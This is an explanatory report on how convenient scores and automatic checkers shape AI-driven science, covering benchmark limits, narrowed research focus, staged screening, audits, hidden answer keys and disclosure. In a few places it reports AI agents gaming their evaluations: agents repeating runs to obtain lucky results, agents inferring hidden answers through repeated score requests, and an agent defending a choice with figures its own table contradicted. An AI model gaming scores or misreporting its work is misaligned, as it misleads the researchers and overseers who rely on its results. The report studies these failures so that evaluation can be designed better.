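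Wang and colleagues checked how often agents might have lost points for possible discoveries. Depending on the agent, 4.5% to 10.9% of unmatched claims were plausible alternatives, while most of the rest contradicted the paper or were irrelevant. The agents therefore lost few points this way, though the proportion was highest for the best agent and may grow as models improve. RCBench has a similar problem, because its error analysis includes cases where the agent's methods merely differ from the paper's. Its developers accept that criteria drawn from an existing paper are not a reliable way to judge a truly new conclusion.

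Expert reviewers can be more flexible. In the persona study, the agent trained a model on the style of harmful answers without the harmful content, and found that this didn't cause broader bad behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues call this result potentially interesting, although it didn't make up for the paper's flaws.

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) tries to get the same flexibility from an automatic score. It argues that a fixed answer key measures "recovery rather than discovery", so it scores how well the evidence supports whatever claims the agent makes. A surprising result can then earn full credit. But without an answer key, the score depends on judging how strong the evidence is, so a persuasive report of a false finding could also score well.

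## What is lost when a measure is chosen for convenience?

A measure chosen for convenience draws researchers towards questions that already have data. It does not count whether a result explains something correctly, meets a requirement nobody can compute or fails in an informative way. It can also help researchers propose ideas faster without speeding up the tests that follow. The evidence for some of these losses is thin, and shared measures have also led to great successes, above all in predicting protein shapes.

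Bisht and colleagues call the underlying mistake the *McNamara fallacy*, after the American defence secretary who judged progress in the Vietnam War by numbers such as enemy deaths. An institution measures what is easy to measure and disregards the rest, then presumes that the rest is unimportant, and finally declares that it doesn't exist. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI pushes science the same way, because systems that learn from a score need problems that can be scored. Unlike Goodhart's law, the fallacy doesn't require anyone to optimise hard for the measure, since much of the harm happens when someone chooses it.

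### Which questions get studied

The main evidence that AI narrows research comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). The study analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

1. A language model read titles and abstracts and picked out 310,957 papers that used AI. Its choices agreed well with those of human experts.
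2. A second model turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together.
3. The team drew random batches of papers with and without AI and measured the diameter of the region that each batch covered.

The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many researchers work on the same topic without building on each other's results.

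Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. The availability of data mattered much more. Scientists also have good reason to choose topics with plenty of data, since those who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't.

The 4.63% is how much narrower the range of AI papers is than that of other papers, not how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrower range can have had little effect on the whole so far. Most of them used older kinds of machine learning, not today's agents. Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that a narrower focus may help scientists replicate and extend results.

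Scientists report the same tendency themselves. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and found "a tilt toward safer questions". According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, nearly half said AI led them to choose more incremental projects with plenty of data, clear criteria and easy checks. Fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to try risky projects, but more than 60% said it had broadened their research. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports Codreanu's explanation that AI can widen a field's ambitions by connecting it with other disciplines, while individual researchers pick safer projects.

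Usage data are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. People use most tools this way, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone has dropped a hard problem.

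Science favoured safe projects long before these tools existed. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2015 survey in which 69% of members of a large American scientific association said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. So AI probably strengthens an existing preference. Nobody knows by how much, because no study has compared similar scientists whose access to AI was decided by chance.

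### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A score usually depends only on the answer, not on the reasoning behind it. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied what such a score can miss. He gave a coding agent a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. In the simulation, light from part of a muon's straight track reaches the detector in a sharp burst, while light from an electron's compact shower of particles arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

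Five agents were free to choose their method, and three of them computed the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range.

| Measure | Distance to the detector | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction in the first 20–25% of the event's time range | 10 metres | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Same | 25 metres | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fraction in the first nanosecond | 10 metres | 0.17 | 0.37 |

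At 10 metres the agents' measure separates the particles well. The last row shows that electrons give the less sharp initial burst, although all three agents said their compact showers make it sharper. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones. If the last photon arrives after 20 nanoseconds, a quarter of the range is 5 nanoseconds. If it arrives after 100, a quarter is 25 nanoseconds, which is long enough to include nearly all the light. The agents were therefore mostly measuring the number of photons. At 25 metres both particles produce only about four photons per event, and the difference disappears.

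A benchmark that tested only at 10 metres would have accepted this result. Eulig found correct results with wrong explanations in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. In one of these runs, the agent correctly rejected a false claim he had planted in the instructions, then defended its choice with numbers that its own table contradicted. When he told five other agents which quantity to compute, all five computed it correctly.

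He suggests using the agent's explanation to predict what happens under a condition the agent did not use as evidence, and then running that case. This test exposed four of the seven bad explanations. He found the other three, from the agents in the table, by computing the first-nanosecond fraction, which requires knowing the right measure in advance. He devised both tests after classifying the runs, so they may catch fewer errors elsewhere.

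Eulig claims only that the failure exists, not that it is common. He studied one physics problem, classified the runs himself and used models that newer ones have replaced. But *EurekaBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many problems, in which agents predict very accurately but propose mechanisms that break common-sense assumptions. Bisht and colleagues also cite *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which examined more than 25,000 agent runs. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

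Eulig accepts that checking only the answer is reasonable when people will use that answer under the conditions in which they tested it. A factory that sorts parts with a classifier doesn't need to know why the classifier works. Reliable measurements don't always require an explanation either. GPT-6 Astra often measured the heated plate's properties correctly without naming the missing physics. A wrong explanation causes harm when someone relies on it to predict a new case, as scientists usually want to do.

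### Requirements left out of the score

A material has to meet many requirements, and the one that is easiest to compute may not be the one that decides whether it is useful. A solid battery electrolyte shows how a second requirement can reverse a ranking. The resistance of one square centimetre of a cell is roughly

$$R = \frac{L}{\sigma} + R_{\text{contact}},$$

where $L$ is the thickness of the electrolyte, $\sigma$ is its conductivity and $R_{\text{contact}}$ is the resistance where it touches the electrodes. Take two invented materials, each 50 micrometres thick. Material A conducts ten times as well, but it reacts with the electrodes and forms a resistive layer.

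| | Conductivity (millisiemens per cm) | Resistance of the electrolyte (ohm cm²) | Contact resistance (ohm cm²) | Total (ohm cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material A | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 |
| Material B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A search that scores conductivity ranks A first by a wide margin, although B makes the better cell. At 5 milliamperes per square centimetre, A wastes about 0.2 volts and B only 0.05. Searching for even higher conductivity would hardly help, because doubling A's conductivity would reduce its total resistance by less than 1%. A would make the better cell only if its contact resistance exceeded B's by less than 4.5 ohm cm².

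These two materials are made up, but Bisht and colleagues note that a search for conductivity does leave out recyclability and environmental impact, as well as stability at the contacts. The missing synthesis routes for computed crystals are another such omission. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, quotes the German chemist Jürgen Caro on metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases. He says chemists already have more than 100,000 structures, and the important task is to keep these stable and reusable in the presence of moisture and impurities, not to develop 100,000 more.

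Missing requirements can be added to the score if a program can estimate them. The search that began with 32 million electrolytes, for example, filtered for cost and density. But nobody has a quick calculation for how a powder will behave in a factory. Combining several requirements into one number also means deciding how much durability to give up for more conductivity. Bisht and colleagues point out that the right balance changes during a project, as researchers learn which problem is holding them back.

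Another reply is that laboratories test the shortlisted materials for the other requirements before building a battery, and drop those that fail. This is a good defence if the omitted requirement is unrelated to the score, because the shortlist will then contain about the same share of durable materials as the full list. If whatever makes a material conduct well also tends to make it reactive, and so less durable, that share will be smaller and the best compromise may not be on the shortlist.

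### Failures and surprises

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 materials left to test, and one failed experiment reveals that 400 of them share a fatal weakness. That experiment saves 400 tests, but a system that scores each material by its performance records only a zero.

Failed experiments can be valuable data. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which chemists trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses. The model was then more successful than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenites. Most such failures are never published, so language models don't learn from them.

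The gap also shows in what models propose. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the background to research questions from recent preprints and had them suggest hypotheses. More than 5,000 of the preprints' authors supplied usable ratings of these suggestions. The researchers also counted null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did.

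Bao and colleagues suspect that this comes from the published literature, which contains few negative findings. They also report that the share of papers without any null statement rose after ChatGPT's release. Many other things changed at the same time, so the rise is weak evidence that AI caused it.

Human ratings are another convenient measure, and Bisht and colleagues argue that training models to please raters makes the models' ideas too conventional. They asked 12 models for new hypotheses based on 102 papers. On the materials papers, asking more models added little variety. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6.

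The experiment compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show that people would do better. Bao and colleagues compared models with human authors. Models without step-by-step reasoning gave answers similar to one another, but reasoning models did not differ significantly from human authors in diversity. This weakens the broader claim about conformity, at least for newer models.

Bisht and colleagues also give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that was impossible for a crystal according to textbooks. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. That may be right, but many human experts also rejected it for years, and Shechtman did not receive his Nobel Prize until 29 years later.

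A fixed score can still reward a surprising solution, such as FunSearch's cap sets, which were new to mathematicians and scored well because they were larger than the known ones. But it can't reward a result that changes the question. In a test by He and colleagues, agents had to discover the hidden law of a simulated world. Those that only optimised their fit to the data failed because they kept refining their explanation of familiar conditions. An agent that also tracked what it had not yet explored found the law.

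### More ideas than anyone can test

Automatic scoring makes it easier to produce promising ideas, but experiments take as long as before. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Physical experiments and data collection were the most common constraint, named by 24% overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering.

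Checking also uses some of the time that AI saves. Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI. The survey covers AI use in general, so it can't show how much of the backlog comes from automatic scoring. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

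A laboratory can benefit from a longer queue of ideas because it can be choosier about which ones to test. How much it gains depends on how well it can rank them. Suppose it has 100 ideas, can test ten, and the quality of the ideas follows a normal distribution. If it picks at random, the other 90 ideas add nothing. If it ranks them perfectly, the ten it tests are on average about 1.7 standard deviations better than a random pick. If its ranking has a correlation of $r$ with quality, the gain is about $1.7r$ standard deviations.

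Language models are a convenient way to rank ideas, but not yet a very good one. Bao and colleagues found that none of the models they tried as judges correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings. Even if those ratings were a perfect guide to quality, choosing ideas with a judge at that level would improve quality by 0.6 standard deviations, which is useful but only about a third of the possible gain. The judges rated nearly every idea as fairly good. They also rated hypotheses from language models as more novel than those from human authors, a preference the scientists' ratings did not support.

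Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders. That priority is sensible because, if testing is the bottleneck, a tenfold increase in ideas will produce far less than a tenfold increase in discoveries.

### The protein-folding defence

The case for shared measures is strong. A common score lets groups compare methods without trusting each other's judgement, and a quick score lets them try hundreds of variations. A good example is the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994.

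A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined, or are about to determine, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequence of amino acids and predict the shape. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experiments. Their main score is

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4},$$

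where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids placed within $d$ ångströms of their measured position. If the four percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of about 92, close to the accuracy of many experiments, and the work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Biology has probably gained more than it lost from having a score to aim at. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), determining one protein structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, while a public database now offers 200 million predicted structures for free.

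Bisht and colleagues reply that AlphaFold solved a problem that people had stated formally, with a clear criterion for success, fifty years earlier. They conclude that we can learn little from it about whether AI can do science without human direction. That is fair, but the defence of shared measures still holds, because choosing a good target and agreeing on a score helped make the advance possible.

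A better objection is that CASP's measure was not chosen mainly for convenience. Contestants could not have seen the correct answers, which came from difficult experiments, and every contest used new proteins. A high score in CASP therefore means that predictions match experimental results, whereas a high score on Matbench Discovery means that they match a simulator's output.

CASP also has some of the usual omissions. Its main score doesn't require an explanation of how a protein folds, and a single predicted shape may not show how the protein moves or which drugs will bind to it. Structural biology also had unusually rich data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the clearest breakthroughs so far tend to come in fields with strong data infrastructure. This supports the defenders, because it shows that such data help produce breakthroughs, but it also helps explain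 why researchers crowd into those fields.

AI has had less to show in materials science. 詹 reports that Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, said AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years, but he had seen no major breakthrough and many people were still exploring new models. This is one expert's opinion, and it may be too early to judge, since another scientist in the same article says a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to an application. But the delay isn't evidence of success, and counts of predicted crystals can't show whether AI has produced a breakthrough.

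### When a convenient proxy does little harm

A convenient proxy is fairly safe if it tracks the target even among the top-scoring candidates, and if later tests find its errors cheaply.

A good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that it tracks the target at the top. If the score and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, their correlation among the selected candidates is

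$$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{rs}{\sqrt{r^2s^2 + 1 - r^2}},$$

where $s$ is the spread of scores among those candidates, as a fraction of the spread among all of them. For the top 1%, $s$ is about 0.31.

| Correlation among all candidates | Correlation among the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.12 |

Even a very good proxy is therefore much less reliable for ranking the best candidates against each other. If it occasionally makes large errors, the correlation at the top can be even lower. The proxy can still produce a useful shortlist, since the candidates it scores in the top 1% are on average far better than the rest. The harm comes from treating the order within the shortlist as meaningful, or announcing the winner without further tests.

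The cost of testing candidates can matter as much as the number of false positives. If 15% of the candidates that pass the proxy are good, a laboratory needs on average 6.7 tests for each success. At $20 a test, each success costs about $130, and hardly anyone would mind the false positives. If a test costs $100,000, that rises to about $670,000, and a better proxy would be worth a lot of effort.

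Program search often meets both conditions. A program's measured speed is close to what the engineer wants, and running the program on a new machine soon exposes a false gain. Molecular docking partly meets them, because molecules with better scores have succeeded more often in laboratory tests, which cost more but are still affordable. Alignment scores are much less safe to rely on. The first method that Anthropic carried over to a production model gave no clear gain, and some errors might appear only after a company has released a model.

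Neither condition prevents researchers from choosing the wrong problem. Tests eventually expose a bad material, but they can't reveal the mistake of ignoring a question because it had no data.

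## How can an automatic check be made more reliable?

Researchers can follow a check with a stronger one, measure how often the check is wrong, fix its rules before the search starts, prevent the system from accessing the answers, and publish every attempt. Each method addresses a different failure, and each takes money or time, or causes researchers to miss some discoveries. None of them can help if the search never proposes a good candidate.

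### Checking in stages

An accurate check takes too many resources to run on every candidate. Staged checking first removes most candidates with a quick check that makes many errors, then runs the accurate check on the rest.

Take 10,000 candidate materials, of which 1% are good. The costs and error rates here are invented.

| Stage | Cost per candidate | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass |
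|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | $0.10 | 90% | 10% |
| DFT | $20 | 95% | 5% |
| Laboratory | $2,000 | 90% | 2% |

The surrogate passes 90 of the 100 good materials and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones. DFT then passes about 86 of those 90 good materials and 50 of the 990 bad ones. The laboratory confirms 77 of the remaining good materials and wrongly passes one bad one. Leaving out a stage makes each good material found much more expensive.

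| Stages used | Total cost | Good materials confirmed | Bad materials passed | Cost per good material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | $20,000,000 | 90 | 198 | $222,000 |
| Surrogate, laboratory | $2,161,000 | 81 | 20 | $26,700 |
| DFT, laboratory | $1,380,000 | 86 | 10 | $16,100 |
| All three | $292,600 | 77 | 1 | $3,800 |

The saving means losing 23 good materials, because every stage rejects some. A looser surrogate that passed 98% of the good materials and 30% of the bad would recover about seven of the 23, at roughly $37,000 each. That is worthwhile only if a discovery is worth more than that amount.

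The calculation also assumes that errors at each stage are independent. A surrogate trained on DFT results reproduces some of DFT's errors, so a bad material that passes the surrogate is more likely to pass DFT too. If DFT passed 50% of the bad materials that got past the surrogate, instead of 5%, the cost per good material would rise from $3,800 to about $15,400.

Real screens also narrow their candidates in stages. *Backward Mapping from Device Targets to Chemical Genomes for Interpretable Discovery* (2026) describes a search for lead-free semiconductors that starts with 13,088 candidates. A learned stability model leaves 5,354, geometric rules leave 733, and DFT leaves ten. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* started with 894 materials that earlier work had reported as stable and narrowed them to 25 priorities for the laboratory. *Thermodynamics-Informed Machine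 Learning for Energy Materials Discovery* describes a perovskite search in which a learned first stage cut computation about tenfold and kept nearly all the relevant candidates. *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines* (2021) offers a formal method for dividing limited computing resources between the stages.

DFT can check the surrogate's doubtful predictions as well as its top-ranked candidates. In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) trained a model to predict which materials a surrogate would get wrong. Given one failure and one success, the model rated the failure as riskier about 94% of the time. They also found that the errors of three surrogates were almost uncorrelated, so a second surrogate could catch some of the first one's mistakes. But they measured this on artificial arrangements of atoms, and errors on realistic crystals may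 be more correlated.

### Auditing passes and rejects

A laboratory can estimate its checker's real error rates by sending a random sample of passes, and another of rejects, to a stronger check.

Suppose a team tests 50 of the 1,080 materials that passed the surrogate and finds that four are good. The estimated share of good materials among those that passed is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 19%. Testing 200 would roughly halve the width of that interval.

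Rejects are harder to audit. The surrogate rejected 8,920 materials, only ten of them good, so a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing even one good material. If the laboratory finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the rejects are good, but the surrogate could still have missed more than 500 good materials. Running 50 known good materials through the surrogate is more informative. If 45 pass, the surrogate accepts an estimated 90% of good materials, with an uncertainty range of 79% to 96%. The true rate for new materials may be lower, because the surrogate's training data may have included the known ones.

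Chemists can also test candidates across the whole range of scores. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review of drug discovery, describes a study that docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor and found that the laboratory hit rate fell almost steadily as the docking scores got worse. A laboratory can use this kind of relationship to estimate how many active molecules it would miss at any cutoff score.

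The sample must be random for the result to apply to every candidate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for mistakes in the answer keys of cybersecurity tests by flagging questions on which at least half of the models gave the same "wrong" answer. The key was wrong for 23.8% of the flagged questions that were checked. The paper does not apply that rate to the tests as a whole, because the questions were flagged for being more likely to have errors.

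Sometimes even the stronger check is inconclusive. *KernelAudit* (2026), which examines the checkers for AI-written graphics-processor programs, therefore calculates the error rate twice, counting undecided cases first as correct and then as bad. If 10 of 50 audited passes are bad and five are undecided, the error rate is between 20% and 30%. The paper also found that the checkers rejected between 9 and 21 of 172 correct programs.

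Some checkers do much better. One in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) wrongly accepted three outputs and wrongly rejected six in an audit of 1,200. However, the audited outputs had predefined labels, and a search may find kinds of error that the audit did not include.

An audit can also become misleading as the system improves. Suppose a design must be both feasible and light, and a checker judges only feasibility. Auditors measure how often it ranks a successful design above a failed one. A perfect feasibility checker always ranks a success above an infeasible design, but it can only guess when the failed design is feasible and too heavy. If a share $q$ of the failures are feasible, its score is

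$$1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

As the system learns to produce feasible designs, $q$ rises and the score falls, even though the checker is still perfect. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) saw such a score drop from 0.83 to 0.52 in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. A developer who responds by retraining the checker on recent designs can make it worse, because those designs include hardly any infeasible ones to learn from. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each component on its own kind of failure and keeping such failures in the training data.

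### Fixing the rules and hiding the answers

If researchers choose the test data, baseline or pass mark after seeing the results, they can turn a failure into a success without meaning to. They can prevent this by writing down the rules before the search, and by committing to one data summary or requiring several to agree. They can also keep a final test that they use only once, though every revised method then needs a new one.

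The TRACES benchmark in *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with hidden answers. An AI agent can see what counts as success, but not the correct answers or the detailed scoring formula. Some tasks also check for leaks. For example, when an agent assembles training text for a language model, the checker measures how much of the hidden test text appears in it and voids the attempt if too much does. In a challenge about Parkinson's disease, the agent must rank possible drugs and explain how they work before the organisers unseal the control data.

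The benchmark also fixes both ends of each scale in advance, with 0 for a trivial method and the top mark for the best attainable result. This makes a weak result easier to recognise. When GPT-5.5 predicted, without tools, whether existing drugs would succeed against other diseases, its raw score was 0.940. Random guesses based only on how common each outcome is score 0.869, so GPT-5.5 got 54 on the rescaled range from 0 to 100.

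Wang, Feng and colleagues say that building a realistic environment with a trustworthy hidden checker is at least as difficult as the task itself. A checker that reveals nothing also can't guide a search, since systems such as AlphaEvolve depend on a score after every attempt. But if the agent can request scores repeatedly, it may work out some of the answers, as Anthropic's agents did in the weak-to-strong study.

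Keeping a proxy test hidden doesn't make it a better measure of the real goal. For example, one group of TRACES tasks concerns virus shells for gene therapy. Researchers ultimately want a shell that reaches the right tissue in a patient, but one of the hidden tests uses laboratory data on whether the virus can assemble and package its DNA.

### Releasing the record

Other researchers can check a result more easily if the developers publish their random seeds, logs and selection rule. Researchers can use the seeds to repeat a run. They can use the logs and the selection rule to see whether a reported success was the only attempt or the best of 20, so they can allow for the winner's curse.

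Ding and colleagues examined what the developers of 24 AI research systems had disclosed.

| Disclosure | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution logs | 9 (38%) |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

Most developers let others run their system, but far fewer provide what is needed to retrace a particular result. The figures for released code and logs are more reliable than those for novelty and selection. One person did the main classification, and when a second person reclassified ten systems from their abstracts, the two agreed on 90% of the entries for released materials but only 60% of those for novelty and selection. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code still ran.

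Storing logs costs little, but they only help if someone reads them. Epoch AI read its logs and found that its agents had repeated runs to get lucky results.

### When a stricter check doesn't help

An obvious response to false positives is to make the checker stricter. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether this leads to better discoveries. They fixed their main criteria before collecting the data.

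The two tasks were scheduling factory orders and offloading, which is deciding how much of a car's computing to hand over to roadside units. The offloading task used the routes of Beijing taxis. In each of 100 matched pairs per task, a small language model proposed 20 decision rules and a program drew another 20 at random. Three checkers then filtered the same proposals. The weak one did minimal screening, the standard one applied all the constraints, and the strict one added a stress test. From each set of 20, the passing rule with the best training score was run once on a fresh test.

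The table shows by how much the model's rule beat the random one on the fresh test, with 95% confidence intervals. It leaves out a few pairs with unusable scores or no passing rule. The two tasks use different scales.

| Task | Weak checker | Standard checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.37 (−1.15 to 1.85) | 0.37 (−1.18 to 1.88) | 0.47 (−1.08 to 2.02) |
| Offloading | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.15) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.15) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |

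In scheduling, the small rise under the strict checker could easily be due to chance, though the study could have missed a real improvement of up to about 0.26. In offloading, the model's advantage shrank by 0.04, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The weak and standard checkers chose the same rule in 199 of the 200 pairs. In scheduling, this happened because rules that broke the constraints scored too badly to win anyway. The agreement also made it impossible to meet the main criterion, which required the advantage to grow at each step. Chen, Zhang and Zhang advise others to look for such problems before setting their criteria.

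The strict checker changed the choice in 23 of the offloading pairs and improved it in only one. In one pair it rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524, and the rule chosen instead scored 0. The stress test assumed the worst radio signal, but the roadside units were using only 4% of their capacity, so the test rejected rules for weaknesses that rarely mattered. When the team later re-tested some of the chosen rules with busier units, the strict checker's choices did better than the weak checker's.

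Widening the pool of proposals helped more in scheduling. Choosing from the model's rules and the random rules together improved the scheduling result by 1.52 over using the model's rules alone, but gave no clear benefit in offloading. The team did this analysis after the main experiment and plans to test the idea properly. The combined pool also had 40 rules instead of 20, so the gain may come from having more candidates rather than more varied ones.

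The title claims more than the study can support. The language model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the best random rule beat its best rule in nearly half of the pairs. The two checkers also differed little. On a separate set of test rules, the strict checker rejected 11% in scheduling and 36% in offloading, while the weak one rejected none and 35%. A capable model with a much stronger checker might give a different result. The study does show that a stricter check can do harm by rejecting good candidates, which auditing only the candidates that pass would never reveal.

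### Choosing what to test

A laboratory therefore has to weigh wasted tests against missed discoveries. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*, combine the two in a single score for any method that picks candidates within a fixed budget:

$$\text{score} = H - \lambda F - \gamma U.$$

Here $H$ is the share of all good candidates that the method selects, $F$ is the share of its selections that are bad, and $U$ is the share of candidates it leaves undecided. The penalties $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ reflect how bad it is to waste a test and to leave a candidate undecided.

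Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are good and only ten can be tested, with a weight of $\lambda = 1$ on wrong picks and $\gamma = 0.3$ on undecided candidates. A bold method picks ten candidates, eight of them good, and scores $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A cautious method picks five, all good, but leaves 50 undecided, and scores $0.5 - 0.15 = 0.35$. The cautious method scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 2.25.

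Basu and Chakraborty suggest setting $\lambda$ to the cost of a wasted test divided by the value of a hit. This value is exact only when the number of selections equals the number of good candidates, because $H$ and $F$ are shares of different totals. If a laboratory selects 500 candidates from a pool with 1,443 good ones, the suggested value is nearly three times too high. The proof assistant Lean has checked 20 theorems about the score, but a correct proof can't show that a user has chosen the right penalties.

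A simpler rule is to keep testing while the next candidate's chance of success times the value of a hit exceeds the cost of the test. Basu and Chakraborty applied a conventional machine-learning model to 41,127 compounds that laboratories had already tested against HIV, of which 1,443 were active.

| Compounds tested, best first | Active compounds found | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 96% |
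| 200 | 172 | 86% |
| 500 | 372 | 74% |

The last 300 tests found 200 active compounds, a success rate of 67%. If a test costs $5,000 and an active compound is worth $50,000, a test is justified when its chance of success is above 10%, so the laboratory should continue well beyond 500 tests. If an active compound is worth only $7,000, the chance has to exceed 71%, and those last 300 tests lose money.

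None of the general-purpose language models in the study improved on this ranking, but they were given at most six labelled examples, while the conventional model was trained on about 33,000. The success rates in the table are probably higher than a search among new kinds of molecule would achieve, because the conventional model had trained on close relatives of some of the compounds it ranked. Its overall score fell when Basu and Chakraborty kept related molecules out of the training data.
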